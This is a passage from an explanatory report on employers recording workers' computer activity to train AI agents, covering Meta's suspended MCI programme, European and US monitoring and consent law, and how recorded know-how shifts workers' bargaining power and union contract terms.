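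Meta made some concessions on 2 June. In a memo reported in Allwork.Space's *Meta Scales Back Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash* (2026), Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in the AI unit, told employees they could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions. His team had also reduced the software's effect on battery life. Kasriel stood by the original privacy protections.

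The pause button would have helped an employee about to open a tax form, but not one who received an unexpected message, and it gave the message's sender no control. To avoid all recording, an employee would have had to pause 16 times in an eight-hour day, if the software allowed it. Exemptions could have been more useful, but employees had to ask for them, and Meta could presumably refuse. The petition's organisers wanted the company to scrap MCI "entirely, immediately, forever".

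### The exposed data and the suspension

Later that month, an employee discovered that people across the company could access data from the programme and filed a security incident report. Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026), another Reuters story, quotes internal documentation listing "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people & performance data" among the exposed material. Another employee pointed out in the discussion that thousands of staff had opened personal tax and medical information on their work computers, trusting Meta to filter it out.

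Quartz reported that Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 0 is the most serious. The company said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data, and one employee who was "incensed" about the exposure also saw no evidence of malicious access. The documented failure is that Meta didn't restrict the data as it had promised.

Meta announced on Monday 22 June that it was pausing MCI while it investigated (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). The software was still recording that afternoon, and the company said it would take time to stop it on every computer. Token Runner's timeline, which takes these dates from WIRED, puts the discovery on 18 June.

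The order of events suggests that the protest had only a limited effect on the suspension. After six weeks of protest, Meta added pauses and exemptions but kept recording, and it stopped only after the data exposure. If Meta had restricted access to the data properly, it might have carried on. The protest may still have made the exposure harder to ignore, since staff were already scrutinising the software and an employee reported the problem.

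In September the programme was still suspended but not cancelled. Business Standard reports that Meta said participation would be optional if MCI returned, which would reverse Bosworth's answer in April. Token Runner checked for later news at the end of October and found no change after 11 September.

### What became of the recordings

Meta has not explained how it used the data it collected between April and June, or whether it trained a model on any of it. Token Runner found that published accounts contradict each other on this. The four employees who described the new AI team were talking about a plan. There is therefore no public evidence on whether two months of recordings made Meta's agents better at using computers, which was the purpose of recording them.

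Some evidence suggests that Meta's agents were not ready to take over much work by the summer. In August, *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that the company had dropped a reorganisation that would have eliminated thousands more jobs, because the AI wasn't good enough. This fits the tests of agents on whole pieces of work, where they could handle parts of a job before they could be trusted with all of it.

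A lawsuit now touches on Meta's promise not to use the data for appraisal. On 13 July, 26 employees sued the company in a federal court in California. They allege that it chose whom to lay off partly using internal AI systems, keystroke and activity-monitoring data, and measures of how much employees used AI (Fox Business, *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*). All 26 had taken protected leave. They argue that people on medical or family leave cannot build up many of the scores involved, and that Meta made no allowance for this (Fortune, 2026).

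Meta says the claims "lack merit and are not based on facts" and that people make its workforce decisions, according to HCAMag's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*. Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs while the case continues but has not decided whether the claims are true, according to the law firm Carlton Fields.

Even if Meta did use keystroke data to select people, it would not necessarily have broken its promise about MCI. The data might have come from security software that Meta already had on its work computers, and MCI had run for only four weeks when the notices went out. The suit also concerns how Meta chose between individuals, not whether it used recordings to decide which kinds of work no longer needed people. If the case gets far enough that Meta must hand over internal documents, they could show which data the managers had.

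### Other employers

Much less is public about other employers that record staff to build agents. The closest match is a large US bank that is a customer of Skan AI. The bank appears to have gone further than Meta, since Skan AI says agents built from recordings of the bank's finance staff already process transactions. But Skan AI's account doesn't cover what the bank told its staff or whether any of them objected.

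The consulting firm in Cullen and Perez-Truglia's trial is instead inviting its employees to train agents, with rewards for some teams. Meta's employees had no such choice in April, and there are no reports that they were rewarded. The trial has no results yet, so we can't yet tell whether inviting employees to train agents produces better agents than recording them.

If Meta brings MCI back as an optional programme, employees who decline will keep more of their privacy, though messages they send to a colleague who takes part could still be recorded. Declining would not make their jobs safer, because the volunteers' recordings could be enough to train an agent.

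## Can workers refuse, and what does the law require of employers?

Whether employees can refuse recording depends mostly on where they work. Meta gave its American staff no way to opt out, but did not install the recording software on its European staff's computers. In most of the United States, a private employer can make monitoring a condition of the job. European Union law requires much more of employers, though it rarely lets an individual employee refuse. Employers must justify the recording, and in some countries they must also reach agreement with workers' representatives.

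### What counts as consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to use personal data only on one of six legal grounds. One is consent, which must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explains these words in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020).

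Consent has to be specific, so if the invoice clerks agreed to security logging, their consent would not cover building an invoice agent. They would also have to know what the recorder captures and why. A notice about "improving our processes" would probably not tell them enough if the firm already planned to automate their work. They would have to agree actively, for example by ticking a box, because silence is not enough.

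The hardest condition to meet is that consent must be freely given. Consent is invalid if the clerk has no real choice, feels compelled or would suffer for refusing, and the law presumes it isn't free when it is a non-negotiable part of a contract. The EDPB thinks employees are unlikely to respond freely when an employer asks to switch on monitoring, because they depend on the employer and may fear the consequences of refusing. Its predecessor, WP29, held that employees are "seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent".

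The EDPB's example of an exception is a film crew that wants to film in part of an office. The employer asks the people who sit there for consent. Anyone who declines loses nothing, because they get an equivalent desk elsewhere until filming ends.

A firm could try to arrange task mining in the same way, but equivalent prospects are harder to guarantee than an equivalent desk. If the volunteers go on to test the invoice agent and then get the jobs supervising it, the clerks who declined are worse off for refusing. The firm would have to keep managers from knowing who declined, or give everybody the same chance at the new jobs.

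Regulators do sometimes accept employees' consent. AKD's *Litigation Chamber rules on validity of employee consent under GDPR* describes a case in which the Belgian data-protection authority found that consent was free despite the imbalance of power. But Birketts' *Greek data protection authority fines PwC over unlawful processing of employee data* discusses a 2019 case in which the Greek regulator fined the accounting firm €150,000 for relying on its employees' consent when that was the wrong legal ground. Even valid consent doesn't entitle a firm to collect data it doesn't need.

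Because employees' consent is rarely valid, European employers usually rely on another legal ground that doesn't require workers' agreement. This spares them a sham choice, but it also means that employers don't ask the workers who would have refused.

### Is taking the job consent enough?

Many employers think that anyone who accepts a job and signs its equipment policy has already consented. The employer owns the computer, pays for the hours and has stated its terms. Workers who dislike those terms can negotiate, work elsewhere or keep private matters on a private phone, much as Meta's technology chief advised. Employees accept fixed hours and a supervisor in the same way. If dependence on an employer makes consent to logging worthless, it is hard to see why consent to the job itself should count. An engineer with three other job offers might also resent a regulator who assumes she can't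 decide for herself.

Labour law already addresses part of this argument. A worker's agreement to a job is binding, but an agreement to work below the minimum wage or without safety equipment is not, because legislators expect that people who need work will accept terms they shouldn't have to. European regulators treat agreement to monitoring similarly. Whether that is justified depends on how much a worker would lose by refusing, which varies a great deal. The engineer could leave next week, while a clerk who needs two months to find another job would lose two months' wages, and the next employer might have the same policy.

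The employers' argument is also much stronger when an applicant knew about the monitoring before accepting the job than when the firm puts old records to a new use. A clerk who signed an equipment policy in 2019 agreed that the firm could check for misuse. Neither side was thinking about training an AI agent, so the signature is poor evidence that the clerk agreed to this.

Even if employers had to get workers' free and informed consent, a clerk who refused alone would do little to protect their job, as would a clerk who hid a method alone. The suppliers whose emails appear in the recordings still wouldn't have agreed to anything.

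### May a European firm mine its security logs?

Suppose the 40 clerks work for a company in the EU that already logs web addresses, file transfers and copied text on its computers to detect data theft. The company gives that reason in its staff notice and deletes the logs after 90 days. The automation team now asks for the logs so that it can look for routines. This would require no new software, and the clerks would not notice any change.

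The GDPR applies even if the security team replaces names with codes, as long as somebody can reverse them. The first obstacle is therefore purpose limitation. When a firm wants to reuse data without consent or a law that permits it, Article 6(4) lists five things it must consider:

| Factor | The clerks' security logs |
|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Weak: catching a data thief has little to do with automating invoices |
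| Context, including the relationship between the parties | The clerks depend on the firm, which told them the logs were for security |
| Nature of the data | Copied text and web addresses may reveal illness, union membership or private messages |
| Consequences for the people concerned | The firm might cut about seven of the 40 posts |
| Safeguards | Codes instead of names, and restricted access |

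Only the safeguards favour the firm, so the reuse is probably unlawful. The firm's best argument is that the GDPR presumes that reusing data for statistics is compatible with the purpose for which it was collected. A count of how often the department copies an amount from a PDF to a web form looks like a statistic. But the presumption has conditions, and according to the GDPR's preamble, nobody may use the results to support decisions about particular people. A table of routines for the whole department might qualify, but a recording of how one experienced clerk resolves disputes, used to train an agent, almost certainly would not.

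The safer course is to start a separate recording for automation, with its own justification. The firm would probably rely on "legitimate interests", another of the six grounds, which has three conditions. The firm's interest must be lawful, and saving money is. The recording must be necessary for that interest, so the firm must consider less intrusive ways to get the same information, such as interviewing clerks or having a few of them demonstrate the task. Finally, the clerks' interests must not outweigh the firm's, which depends partly on whether they could reasonably have expected the recording.

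The answers depend on how the monitoring is designed. A recorder that covers only the invoice program and the accounts spreadsheet, runs for four weeks and stores no screenshots is much easier to defend than one that also records the clerks' email. The firm would have a good reason to record for four weeks, since a shorter recording could easily miss monthly tasks, but less reason to record every clerk for the whole period.

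The firm must tell the clerks what it will collect and why before the recording starts. It will also almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis that the GDPR requires when processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. WP29's guidance on these assessments lists an employer's systematic monitoring of workstations and internet use as an example of such processing. The assessment must describe the recording, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. The firm must seek the views of the workers or their representatives where appropriate. If a high risk remains despite the measures, the firm must consult the regulator before going ahead.

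If the employer relies on legitimate interests, the clerks would have something close to a right to refuse. An employee can object for reasons arising from their own situation, and the employer must then stop using that person's data unless it has compelling grounds that override the objection. A clerk whose screen often shows messages about a disabled child's care might well succeed, because the firm could easily record somebody else. A general dislike of automation would be a weaker reason. A successful objection would remove only that clerk's recordings from the project.

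A regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the GDPR's basic principles.

### What French fines show about necessity

In December 2024 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined a small property company €40,000 for monitoring its staff excessively. The company had installed software called Time Doctor on the computers of people who worked from home, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *France*. Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* reports that the company used it from September 2021 to October 2022. Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025) says the software logged inactivity whenever somebody didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes. The CNIL objected that an employee might be in a meeting or on the phone then. The fine also covered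 two cameras that continuously recorded images and sound in workspaces and break areas.

In December 2023, the French regulator CNIL fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million, partly over measurements from workers' handheld scanners. Amazon called such systems standard in the industry and necessary for safety, quality and efficiency, according to Insurance Journal's *French Regulator Fines Amazon for ‘Intrusive’ Staff Surveillance* (2024). ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin on European court rulings, reports that France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, cut the fine to €15 million on appeal on 23 December 2025.

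The court accepted three measurements that the CNIL had judged unlawful. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* describes them:

- One flagged two scans less than 1.25 seconds apart, to catch mistakes in storing goods.
- Another recorded when a scanner had been inactive for more than ten minutes.
- The third covered inactivity just before and after scheduled breaks.

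The court decided that they went no further than Amazon's legitimate interests required and didn't intrude excessively on workers' privacy or working conditions.

But Amazon had kept every measurement for every worker for 31 days and used them for purposes from planning work to appraising staff. The court upheld the CNIL's finding that this was unlawful, because Amazon hadn't shown why it needed to keep them all for that long. The CNIL had argued that weekly totals for each employee would be enough, according to Freshfields' *What Amazon's fine for excessively intrusive employee monitoring tells us about*. Amazon did not contest other breaches, including failing to inform temporary workers properly.

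The ruling helps employers who monitor for a defined operational reason. It is much less helpful to firms that keep detailed logs in case they become useful, which is how security logs usually reach automation teams. The case also concerned warehouse work, where an inactive scanner is better evidence of a pause than an inactive keyboard is in an accounts department.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, to allocate tasks according to individual behaviour, or to make decisions about promotion or dismissal. Whether task-mining software is high-risk therefore depends on its intended purpose.

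The European Commission's *Employment* gives examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. A law firm's system that allocates cases using associates' billing hours and email response times is high-risk. A courier company's system that tracks parcels and reports likely mistakes to the employee in charge is not, because any monitoring of workers is incidental. By analogy, software that only lists a department's routines is probably not high-risk. Software that identifies the fastest clerks so that an agent can copy them is much closer to the law firm's system, because it has to evaluate people.

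A vendor can sometimes avoid the high-risk rules by showing that its system does only a narrow or preparatory task. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high-risk AI* notes that this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically assess personal aspects such as performance or reliability.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Employers must also assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs it generates for at least six months, unless data-protection or other law provides otherwise. The article does not require employers to obtain the workers' agreement.

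These duties do not apply yet. The Act set their start for August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for workplace systems. Systems already on the market or in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. An employer that buys a tool for ranking staff in mid-2027 might have no duties under these rules for some time, although vendors' frequent software updates could end the exemption sooner.

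Since 2 February 2025, employers have not been allowed to use AI to infer employees' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's guidelines, the way a person types counts as biometric data. A firm may be able to count keystrokes lawfully, but it can't use AI to infer from typing rhythm that a clerk is bored or anxious.

The Act also lets member states keep or introduce laws that protect workers better (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Germany and Italy had such laws long before the Act.

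### Germany: agreement with the works council

Under section 87(1), number 6, of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs its works council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court reads "designed" broadly, so the rule covers any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer promises never to use it that way. This includes task-mining software that records steps under a user account.

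If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair makes a binding decision. An employer that goes ahead without an agreement or a decision risks a court order to stop. Since 2021, the council has also been able to bring in an expert at the employer's cost when it has to assess AI.

The right is limited because many smaller firms have no works council, and section 87 covers the monitoring rather than the decision to automate. Other parts of the Act give weaker rights over that decision. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a council's attempt to block the use of ChatGPT at work. Employees used the chatbot through their own accounts, so the employer couldn't see what they did with it.

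German courts also protect individuals in workplaces without a council. In 2015 a company offered its staff free wireless internet and told them by email that it would permanently log all internet traffic and use of its systems. It gave them a week to object. The company then installed a keylogger on a web developer's computer, which recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots. It dismissed him after he admitted to some private programming and to work for his father's business.

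In July 2017 the Federal Labour Court ruled that the company could not use the keylogger data as evidence, and the dismissal failed. The surveillance was disproportionate because the company had no concrete suspicion of a crime or another serious breach of duty when it began recording. The employee's failure to object to the email did not amount to consent, which is nearly the opposite of the view that an equipment policy is enough to establish consent. But the ruling concerned a search for misconduct, and the court did not decide whether an employer may record work to find tasks for automation.

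### Italy and the United Kingdom

Italy's Workers' Statute of 1970 contains a similar collective rule. Under Article 4, an employer may use equipment that can monitor workers remotely only if it is needed for organisation or production, safety at work or the protection of company property. The employer must first reach agreement with the union representatives or, if that fails, get permission from the labour inspectorate. Italy's highest court held in 2017 that workers' consent cannot replace this procedure, since individuals are easier to pressure than a union.

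A 2015 reform exempted the tools that workers use to do their jobs, so an employer doesn't need an agreement to issue a laptop or an email account. The employer may use the resulting records for any purpose connected with the employment if it has properly informed the workers and respects privacy law. A separate recorder that captures how clerks use their laptops is probably not exempt, because they can do their work without it.

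British employers have no comparable duty to get agreement. The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published guidance on monitoring workers in 2023, which advises employers to choose the least intrusive method and explain to workers what they collect and why. Employers that want to use the records for a new purpose must check that it is compatible with the original one. According to Birketts, the ICO follows the European position that employers can rely on consent only in limited situations.

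The ICO has enforced these principles against an employer that gave its staff no real alternative. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 people at 38 leisure centres. Serco hadn't shown why it needed them when staff could use ID cards or fobs. By the same reasoning, if a few volunteers could show a firm how clerks enter invoices, the firm would find it hard to justify recording the whole department.

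### The United States: notice instead of justification

The main federal law, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, prohibits intercepting electronic communications, but its exceptions cover most workplace monitoring. One exception applies when a party to the communication has consented, and courts often infer consent from a clear policy the employee knew about. Others allow companies to monitor telephone calls in the ordinary course of business or look at messages stored on their own systems.

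Some keystroke logging may not count as interception. In 2004 a federal judge in California dismissed criminal charges against an insurance company employee who had attached a keylogger to a colleague's computer, reasoning that the keystrokes had travelled only from the keyboard to the computer it was connected to. Other judges have disagreed. The law is clearer that an employer may not use a password it finds on a work computer to log in to somebody's private email account without permission.

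Some states also require employers to tell employees about monitoring. Since May 2022, New York has required private employers to give new employees written notice if they monitor email, telephone or internet use. Employees must acknowledge the notice, and the employer must also post it where staff can see it. The state attorney general can seek $500 for a first violation, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each one after that. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. New York's law does not require employers to explain why they are monitoring, so an employee who signs the notice may never learn that the recordings will help build an agent.

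California gives employees more protection. Since 2023 its consumer privacy law has allowed workers at larger companies to ask what data their employer holds about them and, with exceptions, to have it deleted. Regulations that took effect in January 2026 require companies to assess the risks before using software to infer a worker's performance from systematic observation. From January 2027, an employer that lets software replace human judgement in decisions such as dismissals must tell the people affected and, in some cases, let them opt out. As with the EU's AI Act, the rules about decisions may not cover software that only looks for routines, because it doesn't decide anything about a particular person.

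California's legislators tried to go further in 2025 with Senate Bill 7, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have required employers to give notice before using automated systems in employment decisions and barred them from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice rules were so broad that they would cover even harmless tools. The bill dealt mainly with decisions about individuals, so it would have done little to stop a firm from recording clerks to automate their work.

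### Bargaining and protest in the United States

American employees with a union have a stronger position, but only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to one. In a 1997 case involving Colgate-Palmolive, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces federal labour law in most private companies, ruled that employers must bargain with the union before installing hidden cameras. By the same logic, a unionised accounts department could demand negotiations over a keystroke recorder. The employer must negotiate in good faith, but it doesn't have to accept the union's terms, and a union may already have given up its right to bargain over the issue in its contract.

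For a time the NLRB's chief prosecutor, Jennifer Abruzzo, wanted to extend protection to everyone else. In an October 2022 memo, GC 23-02, she argued that tracking movements, recording conversations and monitoring computer activity could deter employees from organising, according to the National Law Review. She proposed that the Board presume a violation when an employer's monitoring, taken as a whole, would tend to deter a reasonable employee. Even an employer whose business needs outweighed employees' rights would normally have had to disclose what technology it used, why, and how it used the information. Disclosing how the information was used would have especially helped workers whose employer was analysing old logs without telling them.

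Abruzzo's successor, acting general counsel William Cowen, withdrew the memo on 14 February 2025, along with many others. In the NLRB's *GC 25-05 Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda* (2025), he said the agency's backlog was no longer sustainable and that "if we attempt to accomplish everything, we risk accomplishing nothing". The withdrawal changed the agency's priorities more than the law. Venable's *Acting NLRB GC Cowen Rescinds Multiple Abruzzo-Era Memos* (2025) points out that such memos direct the agency's staff and are not binding. The Board had also not adopted the memo's proposed test.

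The older law still applies, and it treats employees who act together differently from one who acts alone. Most American employers can dismiss a worker for any reason the law doesn't prohibit, so a clerk who refuses alone to run the recorder has little protection. But the National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, other than supervisors, when they act together over working conditions, even if they have no union. An employer generally couldn't lawfully dismiss clerks for signing a petition against the recorder, like the one many Meta employees signed against theirs. If the clerks stayed at their desks but jointly refused to work with the software running, the employer could argue that this was a partial strike, which the Act generally doesn't protect.

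## How does recorded know-how change workers' bargaining power, and what terms have they won?

A legal right to negotiate entitles the invoice clerks to a meeting with their employer, but the terms they win depend largely on how well each side could manage without the other. Recordings of the clerks' work can strengthen the employer's position by making it easier to manage without them.

### What each side gets if the talks fail

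Suppose a worker and a firm together produce output worth 100. If they can't agree on pay, the worker can earn 40 elsewhere, and the firm can still get 10 from the position, perhaps by having a manager do the most urgent work. Agreeing is worth 50 more than parting (100 − 40 − 10). If they split this gain evenly, the worker's wage is 40 + 25 = 65 and the firm keeps 35. In symbols:

wage = A + ½(Y − A − F) = ½(Y + A − F)

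Y is the joint output, A is the worker's alternative and F is the firm's fallback. An agent trained on recordings can change Y, F or both:

| Situation | Joint output | Firm's fallback | Wage | Firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 100 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| The agent can do part of the work without the worker | 100 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| The agent makes the worker more productive but can't work alone | 130 | 10 | 80 | 50 |
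| The agent does both | 130 | 30 | 70 | 60 |

The wage rises by half of any increase in what the firm and the worker can produce together, and falls by half of any increase in what the firm can produce alone. The worker therefore loses if the agent adds more to what the firm can produce alone than to their joint output.

A firm's fallback rises when an agent can finish cases by itself or lets a newcomer do an experienced person's job. Ekelhart and colleagues cite a company that gave more than 5,000 support workers an assistant trained on the conversations of its most successful staff. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices gained most. The assistant raises the joint output of the firm and a novice, but it also raises the firm's fallback when bargaining with the veterans whose conversations trained it, because the firm could hire a novice instead. The 15% figure measures output,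 so it doesn't show what happened to either group's pay.

Joint output rises more than the fallback when the agent takes over only the easy part of a job, which invoice entry probably is for the clerks. In their 2026 essay, Autor and Thompson warn that AI could make many people's expertise less valuable and a few people's more valuable, though it could also let more people into fields such as health care and law. They expect some of both. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* divides technological change into five kinds and concludes that only one, the creation of new tasks, clearly favours workers. Technology that brings novices up to the level of experts, as the support assistant did, does not fall into that category.

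The wage formula has limits. Many clerks are paid the going rate for clerks, which is close to A, so their employer's fallback hardly affects their pay until many employers use agents and the going rate falls. Firms also seldom cut wages outright, so they would probably give smaller rises and hire fewer people instead.

Evidence from earlier automation is also mixed. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) summarises studies of industrial robots, which found that robots reduced employment and wages in the American areas most exposed to them. In Germany, robots displaced factory jobs without a comparable fall in total local employment, partly because fewer young people entered manufacturing. In Japan, cheaper robots led firms to expand, and employment rose. The formula covers one position at a time, so it leaves out the kind of growth seen in Japan.

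### Strikes, copies and resale

An agent also makes strikes less costly for the firm. At a wage of 65, the firm gets 35 per period from a worker who is working and 10 if that worker strikes, so it loses 25 per striker each period. If the agent raises the 10 to 30, the firm loses only 5, while the striker still gives up the same wage.

The agent would probably do worse during a strike than in a normal week, because the clerks who check its work and redo failed invoices would be on strike. Unchecked mistakes and unresolved disputes would pile up, and strikers keep more of their leverage in jobs where this happens fast. All workers have more leverage before the firm has its recordings, which is a reason to negotiate over a recorder before the employer installs it.

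A firm with ten offices has to find skilled clerks for each. If it records the clerks in one office and builds an agent from the recordings, it can use that agent in all ten. This weakens the bargaining position of clerks in the other nine, even if their contract forbids recording, because the employer can use the agent if talks fail.

If a software supplier learns from the clerks' recordings and sells an agent to other employers, the clerks' alternative gets worse too. In the example, if the alternative falls from 40 to 30 while the firm's fallback rises to 30, the wage falls to 50. *Bargaining strong collective agreements for the digital age*, a guide from CUPE, Canada's largest public-sector union, therefore advises negotiators to make employers' technology and data contracts with third parties conform to the collective agreement. Few workers could check whether these contracts comply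 on their own. Marciniak points out that when data, documentation and expertise are spread across several companies, even the employer may be unable to inspect the system.

### Who owns what a clerk knows?

US law generally gives employees no explicit rights over the data their work produces, according to Cullen and colleagues. Under the "work for hire" doctrine, employers also own the copyright in what employees create as part of their job. Legislators wrote the doctrine with finished products such as reports and designs in mind, when nobody could cheaply record how employees made them.

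Employers' reuse of workers' finished work is already causing disputes. McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, used an AI tool to rewrite a Tacoma reporter's article and published the new version without the reporter's name, according to a Northwest Labor Press account cited in Phillips's *AI, meet CBA*. The reporters' union, the NewsGuild, responded by making AI a central issue in its contract campaign.

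Employers have a good case for owning the recordings. They paid for the hours, the computers and often the training, and a clerk's know-how also comes from colleagues and customers. Ekelhart and colleagues accept that workplace expertise is jointly produced and that "no simple claim of individual ownership survives". But they point out that workers have always taken their methods with them when they leave, in memory and personal notes. If those methods are in an AI system the employer controls, the employer keeps using them and the worker loses access.

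Many workers accept that employers should own recordings of their work. In the experiment by Cullen and colleagues, half of the people who had not seen the video about training AI on recordings agreed that an employer who pays for work should own the by-products, including recordings, and only 14% disagreed. Among those who had seen it, roughly 11% strongly disagreed, compared with 6% of those who had not.

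A firm could keep the recordings and still let workers who leave take some of their know-how with them. Ekelhart and colleagues suggest that AI systems store each lesson separately from the case it came from. A departing clerk could then export a rule such as "query any invoice more than 2% above the order", while the firm kept suppliers' names and prices. The researchers leave open whether software can make this split reliably. Once a firm has tuned a model on the clerk's work, the clerk's contribution is spread across the model's internal numbers and can't be separated out for export. The European right to data portability doesn't solve this, because it covers only personal data that the person supplied, not anything software derived from it.

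### Selling know-how alone or together

Some economists argue that society should treat data as labour, so that the people who produce it are paid. An abstract on The Living Library attributes the present arrangement to companies that benefit from treating data as free, and suggests competition, regulation or "a data labor movement" as remedies. The idea fits employees less well than website users, because employees already receive a wage. Its effect on their pay would also depend on whether they sell their data individually or collectively.

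Suppose three clerks know the same things, and an agent trained on their recordings raises joint output from 100 to 110 and the firm's fallback from 10 to 30. If each clerk owns only their own recordings, one clerk's refusal to sell changes nothing, because the firm can train the same agent on the other two's recordings. The wage is ½(110 + 40 − 30) = 60, which is 5 less than without the agent. If the three negotiate together and can withhold all the recordings, the fallback stays at 10 and the wage is 70. The firm then keeps 40, up from 35 without the agent.

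Cullen and colleagues prove more generally that collective ownership can leave both sides better off. They also list difficulties that their model leaves out. An expert's recordings may be worth far more than a beginner's, so the group could quarrel over the split. The legal basis for collective ownership is also unclear, because workers make the recordings with the firm's equipment. The clerks can withhold only their own recordings, so a joint refusal is worth much less if a supplier can train an equally good agent on recordings of clerks at another firm, or if general AI models improve enough to do without recordings.

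Workers tend to prefer owning their data individually, although collective ownership protects them more. In the 2025 survey, about two-thirds liked the idea of owning and selling their own data, while 46% liked collective ownership and 17% opposed it. Most would not have given up any pay for the policy they favoured.

A newer version of the experiment provides better evidence that some people will give up money to keep their know-how out of AI. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, the researchers offered 971 participants a $10 bonus for survey data they had already produced. Of those who had learned that AI systems train on such records, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others, a much larger gap than in the earlier version.

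### Clauses on monitoring and reuse

The clearest ban on keystroke monitoring in an American contract covers about 25 people, according to Fortune's *Google contract staff reach union deal banning keystroke monitoring* (2024). They write and design Google's help pages but work for the consulting firm Accenture. Under the Accenture and Alphabet Workers Union's *Collective Bargaining Agreement*, which took effect in January 2025, Accenture "shall not use keystroke or mouse monitoring programs to track or assess" any employee in the group.

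The clause is firm, but it leaves gaps that matter for automation. It doesn't mention screenshots, and Accenture could argue that software that pools everyone's clicks without names to find routines doesn't track or assess "an Employee". The union would reply that the software has to track people before it can pool anything, and an arbitrator would have to decide. The ban also binds Accenture but not Google, whose systems the workers use and which the union maintains is their joint employer. In April 2026 the National Labor Relations Board found that Google had broken the law by refusing to bargain over the group's second contract, according to CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable*.

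The agreement also sets up a committee of two workers and two managers that discusses the staff's tools every quarter. Accenture must make a good-faith effort to respond to the feedback, but the committee can't veto a tool.

Other contracts vary widely in how much they protect workers. NLRB Research's *CBA Research Memo* (2026), an AI-written survey of contract clauses, carries a warning that it may contain errors, though it quotes the Accenture ban correctly. According to the memo, a Costa Security Services contract leaves the choice of "video surveillance equipment and electronic monitoring equipment" to management, while a US Federal Aviation Administration contract allows the agency to use information it collects from union representatives' use of its equipment "solely for monitoring compliance with information security regulations and policies".

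That is close to the protection the clerks would need against an automation team that wants their security logs, but it apparently covers only union representatives. AFSCME, an American union for public employees, recommends a broader clause in *Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance in the Workplace* (2026), under which monitoring "will not be implemented, expanded, or modified without prior notice and bargaining". A firm could still mine old logs and deny that it had expanded or modified the monitoring, because it had installed nothing and recorded nothing new. A clause that listed each permitted use of the data would be harder to get around.

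Two-fifths of unionised American workers report that their contract has some provision on automated management or surveillance, according to Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). Members may not know their contracts well, and the most common kind of provision, a duty to give notice, does not by itself prevent an employer from using these systems. Kresge's *Negotiating Tech* (2025) reviewed more than 500 union contracts and compiled technology provisions from over 175 of them.

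German works councils have more bargaining power because an employer needs their agreement before introducing software that can monitor staff. Their agreements commonly list the reports managers may run and forbid using the data to judge individuals. In 2020, IBM's German works council agreed a framework for AI that sorts systems by risk and sets up an ethics council. In Spain, a 2021 law requires employers to tell employee representatives about the rules and parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions or job retention, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Representatives who know what the software does can negotiate over specifics.

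### Clauses on AI training, jobs and gains

Hollywood's unions have won the strongest limits on AI training, but those limits are incomplete. The Writers Guild of America struck in 2023 and won protection for writers' credits and for work that union members do. The agreement does not ban writers from choosing to use AI, and it left open whether studios may train models on their scripts. In the same year the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won terms barring studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent. A studio that uses a digital replica of an actor it has hired must also pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked.

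That is one of the few terms that set a payment for copying a recorded person. The payment is based on the work the copy replaces, which is easier to measure than the value of the data. This works because the copy imitates one recognisable actor. An agent trained on 40 clerks doesn't imitate any particular clerk, so the firm would have to pay them as a group.

In most job-security clauses, employers promise that AI will support people without replacing them. The American Federation of Teachers' *AI Toolkit* (2026) reprints an agreement at Eastern Illinois University under which "No Union-represented positions shall be eliminated through layoffs" as a direct result of generative AI. The Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* describes a contract for seven workers at Solid State Books in Washington that allows AI to enhance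 their work but not to replace or displace human labour.

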